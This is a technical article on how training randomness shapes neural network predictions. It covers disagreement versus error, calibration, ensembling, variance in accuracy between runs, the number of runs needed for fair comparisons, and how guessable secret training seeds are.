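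Error and disagreement do not have to be equal for each image. In the example, each run misclassifies a given cat with probability 0.3, but two runs disagree about it with probability 0.42. For a dog, the error is 0.7 and the disagreement is again 0.42. In real networks, too, many images have more disagreement than error and many others have less. Jiang and colleagues therefore reject a simpler explanation, that every image is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that every run guesses at random, because error and disagreement would then match on each image.

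If the equality holds, a developer can estimate a network's error on new images without labeling them, by training the network twice and measuring how often the two runs give different answers. The proof covers averages over many runs, but Jiang and colleagues found that a single pair usually gave a close estimate.

### How well the equality holds

The results of Summers and Dinneen allow a check on networks they trained for other purposes:

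| Network and dataset | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.86% | 0.56% |

On CIFAR-10, the rate at which two runs disagree is within 0.7 percentage points of the error rate. On ImageNet, disagreement is only about three quarters of the error rate, and on handwritten digits about two thirds. Estimating the ImageNet network's error from disagreement would give an accuracy of 79.3%, but the actual accuracy is 71.9%.

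Jiang and colleagues tested the equality more directly. They trained ResNet-18 on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which made errors much more common, and estimated the calibration from 100 networks per condition:

| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
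| Training images and initialization | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |

The calibration error in the last column limits how far disagreement can be from the error rate. Subtracting the formulas in steps 1 and 2 and grouping by the value of $q_c$ gives

$$E[D]-E[\mathrm{err}]=\sum_q(1-q)\Big[q\sum_c P(q_c=q)-\sum_c P(y=c,\,q_c=q)\Big].$$

At vote share $q$, the bracket compares the number of correct labels that calibration predicts across all classes with the actual number. The calibration error is the sum of the brackets' absolute values. Since $1-q$ is at most 1, the gap is at most the calibration error. The formula also shows that calibration need only hold for all classes combined, a weaker condition that Jiang and colleagues call class-aggregated calibration.

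The bound was loose in the experiment. When only the initialization differed, it allowed a gap of 9.8 points, but the actual gap was 3.0. Positive and negative brackets can cancel in the gap but not in the bound, and the factor $1-q$ shrinks the contribution of images on which nearly all runs agree.

### When calibration fails

Disagreement depends only on the networks' answers, while the error rate also depends on the labels. If 50 of the 100 images in the example were cats and 50 were dogs, two runs would still disagree on 42 images, but each would make $50\times0.3+50\times0.7=50$ errors. With 90 cats and 10 dogs, each run would make only 34 errors.

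Disagreement between runs most clearly underestimates the error when all runs make the same mistake. In an extreme case, runs of the linear classifier with a one-bit change never disagreed, although the classifier was far from perfect. A wrong label in the test set has a similar effect, because runs that all recognize the image correctly are all counted as wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Disagreement is useful for estimating error when labels are missing, but checking calibration on the new data requires those labels. It also isn't safe to assume that calibration carries over from an earlier dataset. In their experiments, calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on images from the same source as the training data, so the estimate is least reliable when a user most needs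 a reliable one.

Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem adds little to its assumption. They rewrite it in ordinary probability notation, where disagreement is the error rate implied by the combined votes, and calibration means almost directly that this implied rate matches the actual error rate on average. Jiang and colleagues accept the point about labels, and they do not explain why training produces calibrated votes. The theorem therefore connects two observations about trained networks but does not show how training produces either.

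Disagreement between two runs is not always close to the error rate when the test images differ in style from the training images. Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate for most combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

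### Variation in probabilities and logits

Two runs can agree on the class and still differ in confidence. With two classes, a network's prediction depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two logits. A gap of 2 gives the preferred class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Two runs with these gaps count as agreeing, but a program that refers every case below 95% to a person would refer the first and not the second.

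*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* compares networks by their logit gaps. The experiments trained a small convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 100 runs for each source of randomness. They compared the distribution of each network's logit gaps on all test images with the distribution of the other 99 networks' averaged gaps. The difference is measured by the share of the network's gaps that must be discarded before a statistical test no longer detects a difference between the two distributions. A small share means that the network is typical of those trained the same way.

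Two networks had similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average, but one was undecided, with a gap near zero, on many more images than the other. The paper suggests that such a network could be easier to attack, but does not test this. The distributions also kept moving closer to the average after accuracy had stopped improving much, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have concluded too early that the networks had settled.

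The measure compares whole distributions, so it can miss differences in the answers to particular images. If one network were confident about the first half of the test images and undecided about the second, and another were the reverse, their distributions could be identical. The correlation of logits used by Summers and Dinneen avoids this problem by comparing the networks image by image. For ResNet-14, longer training made the logits of different runs less alike, with the correlation falling from 0.922 after 50 epochs to 0.871 after 500 and 0.828 after 2,000. Disagreement, the share of images given different top classes, hardly changed, at 11.4%, 10.7% and 11.2%.

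Retraining can also change the predicted probability, which some applications use directly. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) examines how much one person's predicted medical risk changes when a developer retrains the model. In one simulation, 100 models, each trained on 500 people, predicted the risk for a person whose true risk was 38.1%. The study ran this test once with resampled training data and once with fixed data and new seeds. Under both kinds of change, neural networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression, a linear method, in both simulated and clinical data. If treatment depends on whether a risk exceeds a threshold, a new seed alone can change the decision for someone close to it.

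### Averaging several networks

Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks makes the result more stable. For a given image, let the margin be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve across runs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the highest other logit always belongs to the same class. Averaging $N$ runs leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so the averaged margin is less likely to have the opposite sign from $\mu$.

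If $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, a single run is wrong 31% of the time, and two single runs disagree with probability 43%. Two averages of five runs each disagree with probability 23%, and two averages of twenty with probability 2.5%. An image with $\mu=0$ is equally likely to get either answer, however many runs go into each average. Averaging $N$ runs narrows the range of margins within which an image is unstable in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so total disagreement should fall at about that rate.

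Summers and Dinneen measured the effect with ResNet-14:

| Networks in each average | Disagreement between two averages | $10.7\%/\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The measured values fall slightly faster than the simple rule predicts. Logits also became more alike, with a correlation of 0.992 between averages of twenty networks. Combining two such averages raised accuracy by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.82 for two single networks, so averaging twenty networks had already provided most of the benefit.

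Averaging also stops disagreement from tracking error. As $N$ grows, two averages agree on more images, including those on which most runs make the same mistake. Their disagreement can approach zero even though their error rate cannot fall below that of the infinite average. A defender who averages many retrained copies therefore gets better and more consistent answers but loses most of the unpredictability that retraining provided.

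### Test-time augmentation and snapshots

Averaging twenty networks takes twenty training runs, but Summers and Dinneen tested two methods that need only one run. Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several versions of an image and averages its outputs. On CIFAR-10, the versions were the crops and flips used in training. The other method lets the learning rate fall to zero and jump back up every 100 epochs, saves a snapshot of the network at each low point, and averages the outputs of the five snapshots.

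| Method (ResNet-14) | Network evaluations per image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 10.7% |
| Image and its mirror image | 2 | 8.2% |
| 81 crops | 81 | 8.8% |
| 81 crops, each with its mirror image | 162 | 6.9% |
| Five snapshots | 5 | 6.1% |
| Five snapshots with all crops and mirror images | 810 | 4.6% |

Adding one mirror image reduced disagreement more than adding 80 more crops did. Neighbouring crops share most of their pixels, so the network probably makes very similar mistakes on them, and averaging cancels few of those mistakes. Averaging all 162 versions matched the disagreement of averaging two separately trained networks, with half as much training but 81 times as many evaluations per image. The snapshots offered a better tradeoff, but they were still less consistent than averages of five independent networks, which disagreed on 4.1% of the images.

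For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test-time augmentation reduced disagreement from 4.8% to 3.4%, snapshots to 2.9%, and the two together to 2.2%. On ImageNet, flips and nine crops helped less, lowering disagreement from 20.7% to 18.2%, while snapshots lowered it to 14.4%. Snapshots made almost no difference on handwritten digits. They reduced disagreement in a small language model from 17.4% to 13.7%, but made its predictions slightly worse.

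### New training data and new seeds

Developers often retrain a network because they have new data, which changes both the training data and the random seed. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with 10,000 training images. Networks trained on different images disagreed on 35.4% of the test images, while networks trained on the same images in a different order disagreed on 30.2%. Changing only the order therefore produced about 85% as much disagreement as using entirely new data.

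Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and other materials, such as whether a drug can enter the brain. They used nine datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples. Each run trained on a new sample of the same size as the training set, drawn from it with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. Two such runs disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples, although their accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average.

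Both the seeds and the data varied in these runs, but the choice of training examples was the main cause of disagreement. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks trained on one sample with different starting weights and compared the result with a similar average from another sample. If seeds had caused most of the disagreement, it should have fallen sharply, as it did for ResNet-14, but on eight of the nine datasets it changed by less than one point. When each of the five networks had its own sample, a method called bagging, disagreement fell by 40% to 54%.

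The image and chemistry experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason for the contrast. The chemistry networks had only two hidden layers and trained for 30 epochs. With a few hundred examples, leaving out a third can also remove most of the information about a rare type of molecule. Still, the results show that averaging over seeds does not guarantee stable answers when the data change.

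Disagreement did not equal error for the chemistry networks either. Across the nine datasets, it was only 52% to 77% of the error rate. The theorem holds for any source of randomness, including new samples, so the votes cannot have been calibrated. The runs agreed on wrong answers too often, and a chemist who used disagreement to estimate the error would have underestimated it on every dataset.

Disagreement still helped identify individual predictions that might change. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked the test examples by how often ten runs disagreed about them. The top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the disagreements, depending on the dataset. With just one additional run, the top 30% contained 48% to 83%. Where one class was much rarer than the other, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable. In one dataset on whether molecules can enter the brain, two runs disagreed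 on 18.0% of the molecules that cannot, the rarer class, and on 5.2% of those that can.

Prastalo and Jablonka also trained pairs of networks on separate samples with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same molecule, and then averaged each pair. On the dataset used to tune the penalty, disagreement between retrained pairs was 5.7%, compared with 16.1% for single networks. Across all nine datasets, the median reduction in disagreement was 65%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on one dataset. The penalty encourages agreement even on wrong answers, so a low disagreement rate after such training is not evidence of a low error rate.

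## How much accuracy differs between runs

Two ResNet-18 runs can disagree on one test image in twenty and still differ in accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, because most of their disagreements cancel out. Let $m$ be the number of images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. Neither run is expected to be better, so each network is equally likely to be the correct one on any of these images. If the outcomes are also independent across images, the difference in the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt m$. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, $m$ was about 420, which gives a typical difference of about 20 images, or 0.2 percentage points. If the same network had been right on all 420 images, the difference would have been 4.2 points.

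### 60,000 runs at each training length

Jordan trained the nine-layer residual network 60,000 times at each of three lengths and also tested 60,000 untrained networks:

| Epochs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Best run minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The 64-epoch networks had a mean accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a range of 1.4 points. A range grows with the number of runs, so ten runs from a normal distribution with this standard deviation would span only about 0.46 points on average.

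### Lucky seeds

A few seeds produced networks with more than 95% accuracy, which made over 10% fewer errors than the average network. Such a network might be better in general, or it might just happen to suit the 10,000 test images. To find out, Jordan split the images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and compared each network's accuracy on the two.

After short training, networks that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs this relationship had almost disappeared, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the top quarter of runs on the first half were about 0.27 points above average there but only 0.02 points above average on the second half. Retraining many times and keeping the best run therefore raises the reported accuracy but barely improves the network.

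### Independent errors

Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. The variance of test error between runs has one part from the individual images and one from pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_{i}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}\Big].$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$ is positive if runs that get image $i$ wrong also tend to get image $j$ wrong. If errors are independent, every covariance is zero and only the first sum remains.

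Image 776 is classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and image 796 in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, $0.362\times0.607=21.97\%$ of runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference that chance can explain. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five had actual and predicted shares that differed by 2 percentage points or more, and the images in those pairs look alike.

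The check on pairs is weak on its own, because correlations too small to notice in any one pair can add up over 50 million pairs. The total variance is a better test. After 64 epochs, the independent-errors formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. After 4 epochs, it predicts 0.22 points, but Jordan measured 0.56. An average covariance of 0.00003 would produce that excess.

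### Why the binomial formula gives too much

A common shortcut treats test accuracy as the result of $n$ identical coin flips, which gives a variance of $\mathrm{err}(1-\mathrm{err})/n$. For an error rate of 5.58% on 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.23 points. That variance is about two and a half times what Jordan measured between runs.

The shortcut fails because images are not equally difficult. Suppose the average error rate is 10%. If every image has that error rate, the average of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is 0.09. If 80% of images are always classified correctly and the other 20% are misclassified half the time, the average is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$. Images that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the variance.

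The binomial formula does estimate how far a network's test accuracy may be from its accuracy on new images. A new test set would contain a different mix of easy and hard images, and the formula includes this variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that the formula roughly matched the variation between runs when each run used a new random split of the data. In Jordan's case, the 0.23 points combine 0.145 points from the run and about 0.18 points from the choice of test images (the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total). All networks tested on the same images share the second part.

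For two-class problems, Jordan derives a better shortcut from class-wise calibration. With two classes, two runs disagree on an image with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, and calibration makes the average disagreement equal the error rate. The average of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is then half the error rate, so if runs differ little in true accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)\approx\frac{\mathrm{err}}{2n}.$$

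The formula can estimate the standard deviation of accuracy between runs from a single run. With 10% error on 10,000 images, it gives 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.30 from the binomial formula. Jordan tested it on 511 two-class problems, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in spread across those problems.

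For $k$ classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance, averaged over test sets, is at least $\mathrm{err}/(nk)$. In the ten-class case, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the measured value. If a calibrated recipe makes errors, its test-set accuracy must therefore vary somewhat between runs, even if all its networks are equally good on new images.

### Estimating distribution-wise variance

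Nobody can test a network on every possible image, but the excess over the independent-errors formula reveals how much true accuracy varies. If one run really is better than another, it makes fewer errors across many images at once, which shows up as positive covariance. Jordan proves that the following estimate is correct on average over random test sets:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big].$$

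For 64 epochs, the rounded figures give $0.149^2-0.145^2\approx0.0012$, whose square root is 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033, using unrounded figures. The distribution-wise variance is therefore about 20 times smaller than the test-set variance. For 10,000 new images, the expected number classified correctly would typically differ by only a few between networks trained with different seeds.

The estimate subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it needs a great many runs. With 100 runs, the number Summers and Dinneen used, the uncertainty in the test-set variance alone would be more than twice as large as the quantity being estimated, so they could not have measured it reliably.

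A defender who picks a secret seed at random loses almost no accuracy on ordinary images compared with one who searches for the best seed.

### When some runs really are better

Short training is one exception. After 4 epochs, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.52 points, almost as large as the 0.56 points measured on the test set.

Unstable fine-tuning can also cause real differences in accuracy between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 points for BERT-large. The distribution-wise standard deviations, which exclude noise from the finite test set, were 0.21 and 2.08 points, a hundredfold difference in variance. For BERT-base, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points above average on the test set,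 so searching for a good seed was nearly useless. Searching can find a better model for BERT-large, whose runs could differ by more than 15 points.

Accuracy also varies more when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
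|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images intended to match the original) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (shifted) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (shifted, many sketch-like images) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (shifted, sketches) | 0.257 |

The variance in accuracy between runs is 57 times as large on sketches as on the validation set. Among 50 runs, at least two will usually differ by more than one point on sketches, even though all 50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

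A run that does well on one kind of shifted image does not generally do well on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, explaining 14% of its variance, but essentially unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. Jordan leaves the cause open but points to a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out for a simple linear classifier. In that theory, classifying new kinds of images can depend on features that the training data never constrained, so the starting weights still influence how the network uses them. In the two-weight network described earlier, for example, the second weight had no effect in training but changed the answer on a new image.

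### Augmentation as a source of variance and a way to reduce it

Varying only the random crops and flips produces about as much spread between runs as varying every source of randomness. But removing augmentation doesn't necessarily make runs more alike. In Jordan's experiment, a recipe without augmentation had unusually high variance.

Removing augmentation lowers accuracy, and less accurate networks usually vary more between runs. To control for this, Jordan compared training without augmentation to training with augmentation on a fixed 20% of the images. Both gave a mean accuracy of about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation, so the standard deviation was almost twice as high. Averaging the predictions of many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and to 89.8% with the reduced data. The larger gain suggests that the unaugmented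 networks made more varied mistakes.

Fixing the augmentation seed is different from removing augmentation. With a fixed seed, the network still trains on cropped and flipped images, and the other sources of randomness can still produce the full spread in accuracy. Without augmentation, the network sees the same 50,000 images in every epoch. One possible explanation is that augmented images rule out some of the solutions that different runs would otherwise reach, but Jordan does not identify the mechanism. The experiment also cannot rule out that a smaller training set lowers variance at a given accuracy, which would account for part of the ratio.

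### Learning rate

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks at each of 13 learning rates between about 0.001 and 4. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest mean accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling the rate to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance, which is the variance in accuracy on the underlying data distribution, rose fivefold. Most of the spread in test accuracy comes from the test set being finite, so the spread may barely change even when the networks' accuracy on the full distribution varies much more.

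Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not cause significant distribution-wise variance. The evidence comes from one network trained on one dataset, and the link is less clear in results from image generators.

### Image generators

For image generators, the training seed affects measured quality much more than the choice of generated samples. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred generators on ImageNet and scored them with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in 50,000 generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

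The main experiment used 25 separately trained copies of one model and generated ten sets of pictures from each. FID scores for sets from the same network had a standard deviation of 0.137. The 25 networks' average scores had a mean of 34.74 and a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. Generating more pictures from one network therefore cannot show how much the score would change after retraining.

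They also varied the sources of randomness separately:

| What varied | Standard deviation between networks (FID) |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the images during training | 0.336 |
| Initialization | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| All three | 0.438 |
| Only hardware rounding | 0.047 |

As in the classifiers, the variances do not add, since independent sources would give about 0.50. But no single source produced the full spread, and rounding produced almost none. The networks that differed only in rounding still ended with different weights, typically 5–6% apart relative to their size. So the extreme sensitivity to rounding in ResNet-14's predictions does not extend to every system and measure.

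Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean score. For the largest model, the best of about 20 seeds had the same score after 1 million steps as the worst had after 2 million. A researcher who compared those two runs could credit a method with halving the training steps needed when the difference came from the seed.

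The ranking of seeds also depends on how the generator is used. Guidance is a setting that pushes pictures more strongly towards the requested class. When Dufour and colleagues tuned it separately for every network and sample, the relative spread fell from 1.26% to 0.67%, but 8 of the 25 seeds moved by at least five places in the ranking. Unlike in Jordan's classifier, the relative spread in their learning-rate experiments was not lowest at the best learning rate. This doesn't refute Jordan's conjecture, because FID and classification accuracy are very different measures, but it is a reason not to apply the conjecture to generators.

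### Language models

Results from language-model pretraining partly support the idea that one source of randomness can produce most of the spread between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a model with 300 million weights five times for each source. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only initialization varied, 0.0072 when only data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Five runs are too few to distinguish these values.

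Benchmark scores can vary between runs even when the loss is stable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across seeds, even with the data order fixed. Their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, was relatively stable.

Accuracy can vary even more between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a large language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had found from changing the data or the recipe, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One comparison across 15 separately trained models still held up.

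The low run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so its lower accuracy was not due only to worse reasoning. Accuracy varied between runs, but all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 points, though with only three runs its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

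Other fine-tuning experiments range from almost no variation to complete failure:

- *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a mean accuracy of 69.7% and a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another dataset, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, but the share of positive examples that the model found varied by 25.6.
- In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the language model Llama-2 trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One seed suffered no loss, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed entirely.
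- *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports accuracies of 86.8% to 86.9% for four seeds with all the training data. With a fifth of the data, two seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.59 points.
- In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-weight model had a standard deviation of about one point, both on familiar and on new kinds of tasks.

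A model's size is a poor predictor of how much its scores will vary between runs, so a developer has to measure the spread for the particular training recipe, amount of data and metric.

### Comparing two methods fairly

If each method has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two averages of $R$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ with the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs about

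$$R=2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. The first two rows below apply the formula to Jordan's 64-epoch recipe. The others come from *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's pretraining:

| Recipe | Spread between runs (points) | True gap (points) | Runs per method |
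|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.15 | 0.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.15 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 3 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 2 | 99 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the spread in test-set accuracy, even though the networks hardly differ in true quality. Training once is enough to get a good classifier, but finding out which of two recipes is better requires averaging over several runs, because each run's accuracy on the test images varies by chance.

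Large differences between methods can be detected with far fewer runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text for pretraining, with five seeds each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run of the better method scored higher than every run of the other. The paper repeated runs only at the smallest model size, because repeating them for larger models would have taken too much compute.

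When retraining would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This method can miss a run that scores poorly throughout its final phase, like the one that scored 68.7 in Greek.

Giving both methods the same seeds may not help much either. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent to find an object in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for both. Detecting a 5-point gap would take 43 pairs of runs, compared with about 45 unpaired runs of each agent, based on their separate spreads of 8.7 and 8.2 points. There is even less reason to expect a benefit in long CIFAR-10 training, because changing a single bit of one weight makes two runs vary about as much as using different seeds does.

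The choice of score can add noise. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no score based on a success threshold. Replaying the saved agents with new random actions changed this score for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point gap took 93 pairs of runs using this score, but only 11 using the final success rate.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends varying as many sources of variation as possible, including the split between training and test data and the hyperparameter search. That search alone caused about as much variance as initialization. Tuning one method carefully and another only once could therefore create a gap between them that running more seeds would not correct.

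More runs also cannot make up for too few test examples. Even with unlimited runs, a test set of 10,000 images leaves about 0.18 points of uncertainty in the average accuracy of Jordan's recipe on new images. Part of this uncertainty cancels when comparing two methods that misclassify many of the same images. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points took 21 pairs of runs if the estimate applied only to the 64 test maps, but 178 if it applied to new maps. With only 64 test maps, no number of runs would have been enough to estimate the weaker agent's success rate on new maps that precisely.

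## What an attacker can learn about or do to the training randomness

A secret seed costs a defender almost no accuracy, but whether it protects anything depends on what the attacker knows and can do.

### What a defence needs

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only a small secret, such as a cryptographic key. This assumption, Kerckhoffs' principle, dates from 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing the defences of neural networks, adopts the principle and sets two conditions for a secret. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that a defence should at least account for an attacker who knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can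 query the network.

For training randomness, these conditions become three requirements:

- The attacker cannot predict how the random choices turn out.
- Different outcomes change the outputs that the attack relies on.
- The defender can afford a new draw.

A new draw of the training randomness takes a lot of computation because it requires a complete training run. The defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to transform every image before it reaches the network, so changing the key also requires retraining.

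Drawing new randomness for each query takes far less computation than retraining a network, and that randomness is also harder to extract. A trained network keeps its weights, so every answer gives the attacker more information about the same random draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes an extreme case, a defence that adds one fixed random vector to all outputs. The attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

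How well training randomness meets the requirements depends on what the attacker knows or can influence. An attacker who knows only the training recipe can train similar networks. One who also knows the seed may be able to repeat the run, and one who can influence the random choices may not need to predict them.

### How many runs are possible

The randomness in a choice between $N$ equally likely outcomes is $\log_2 N$ bits. For one epoch's order of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this is $\log_2(50{,}000!)\approx708{,}000$ bits. The order of images within a mini-batch affects only rounding. With mini-batches of 128, there are 390 full batches and one of 80 images, and ignoring the order within them leaves

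$$\log_2\frac{50{,}000!}{(128!)^{390}\,80!}\approx 429{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

Some programs discard most of this randomness by cutting the data into batches before shuffling. The same images then always share a batch, and only the order of the 391 batches varies, which leaves about 2,800 bits of randomness. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that a search of public code found about 290 files, 2.6% of the total, that do this.

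The seed sets a much lower limit. A 64-bit seed allows at most $2^{64}$ different runs, about $1.8\times10^{19}$, however many epochs each lasts. If the seed is always the same number, such as 42, only one run is possible.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined where common machine-learning software gets its seed if the user doesn't set one:

| Software | Default seed |
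|---|---|
| PyTorch | the operating system's randomness, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | the operating system's randomness |
| TF.Keras | a random integer from 1 to a billion (30 bits) |
| Keras | a fixed piece of text |
| JAX | none; the user has to supply one |

A clock is a poor source of seeds because an attacker may know roughly when the program started. Prabhu and colleagues describe a library that uses the server's clock to seed the noise that protects users' data. If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker can narrow the start to ten seconds, ten million seeds remain (about 23 bits), and the attacker can try them all offline.

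Guessing a training seed is harder, because the obvious way to check a guess is to train a network with it. If a run took one minute on one GPU, checking ten million guesses would take 19 GPU-years, or about a week on 1,000 GPUs. Trying all $2^{64}$ seeds would take 35 trillion GPU-years.

The probabilities a language model gives to text may reveal something about its training order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a language model tends to give higher probability to text it saw later in training. They correlated these probabilities with the known training order for more than 40 models fine-tuned from public ones. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of showing so strong a correlation.

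The test is meant to let developers prove that someone is using their model. An attacker with the training text could also use it to check a guessed seed, by generating the order that seed produces and looking for the correlation, without training anything. The experiments do not show whether this would work for an image classifier that sees every image hundreds of times.

The starting weights can leave traces too. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a test on a language model's internal signals still linked it to its own starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). At the test's 1% significance level, about 100,000 of ten million wrong guesses would also pass. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that can distinguish text from models trained on the same data with different seeds, though the models became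 more alike with long training.

### Unpredictable weights, predictable answers

Much of the randomness in the weights doesn't affect the network's outputs. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer of 512 can encode almost 3,900 bits without changing any output.

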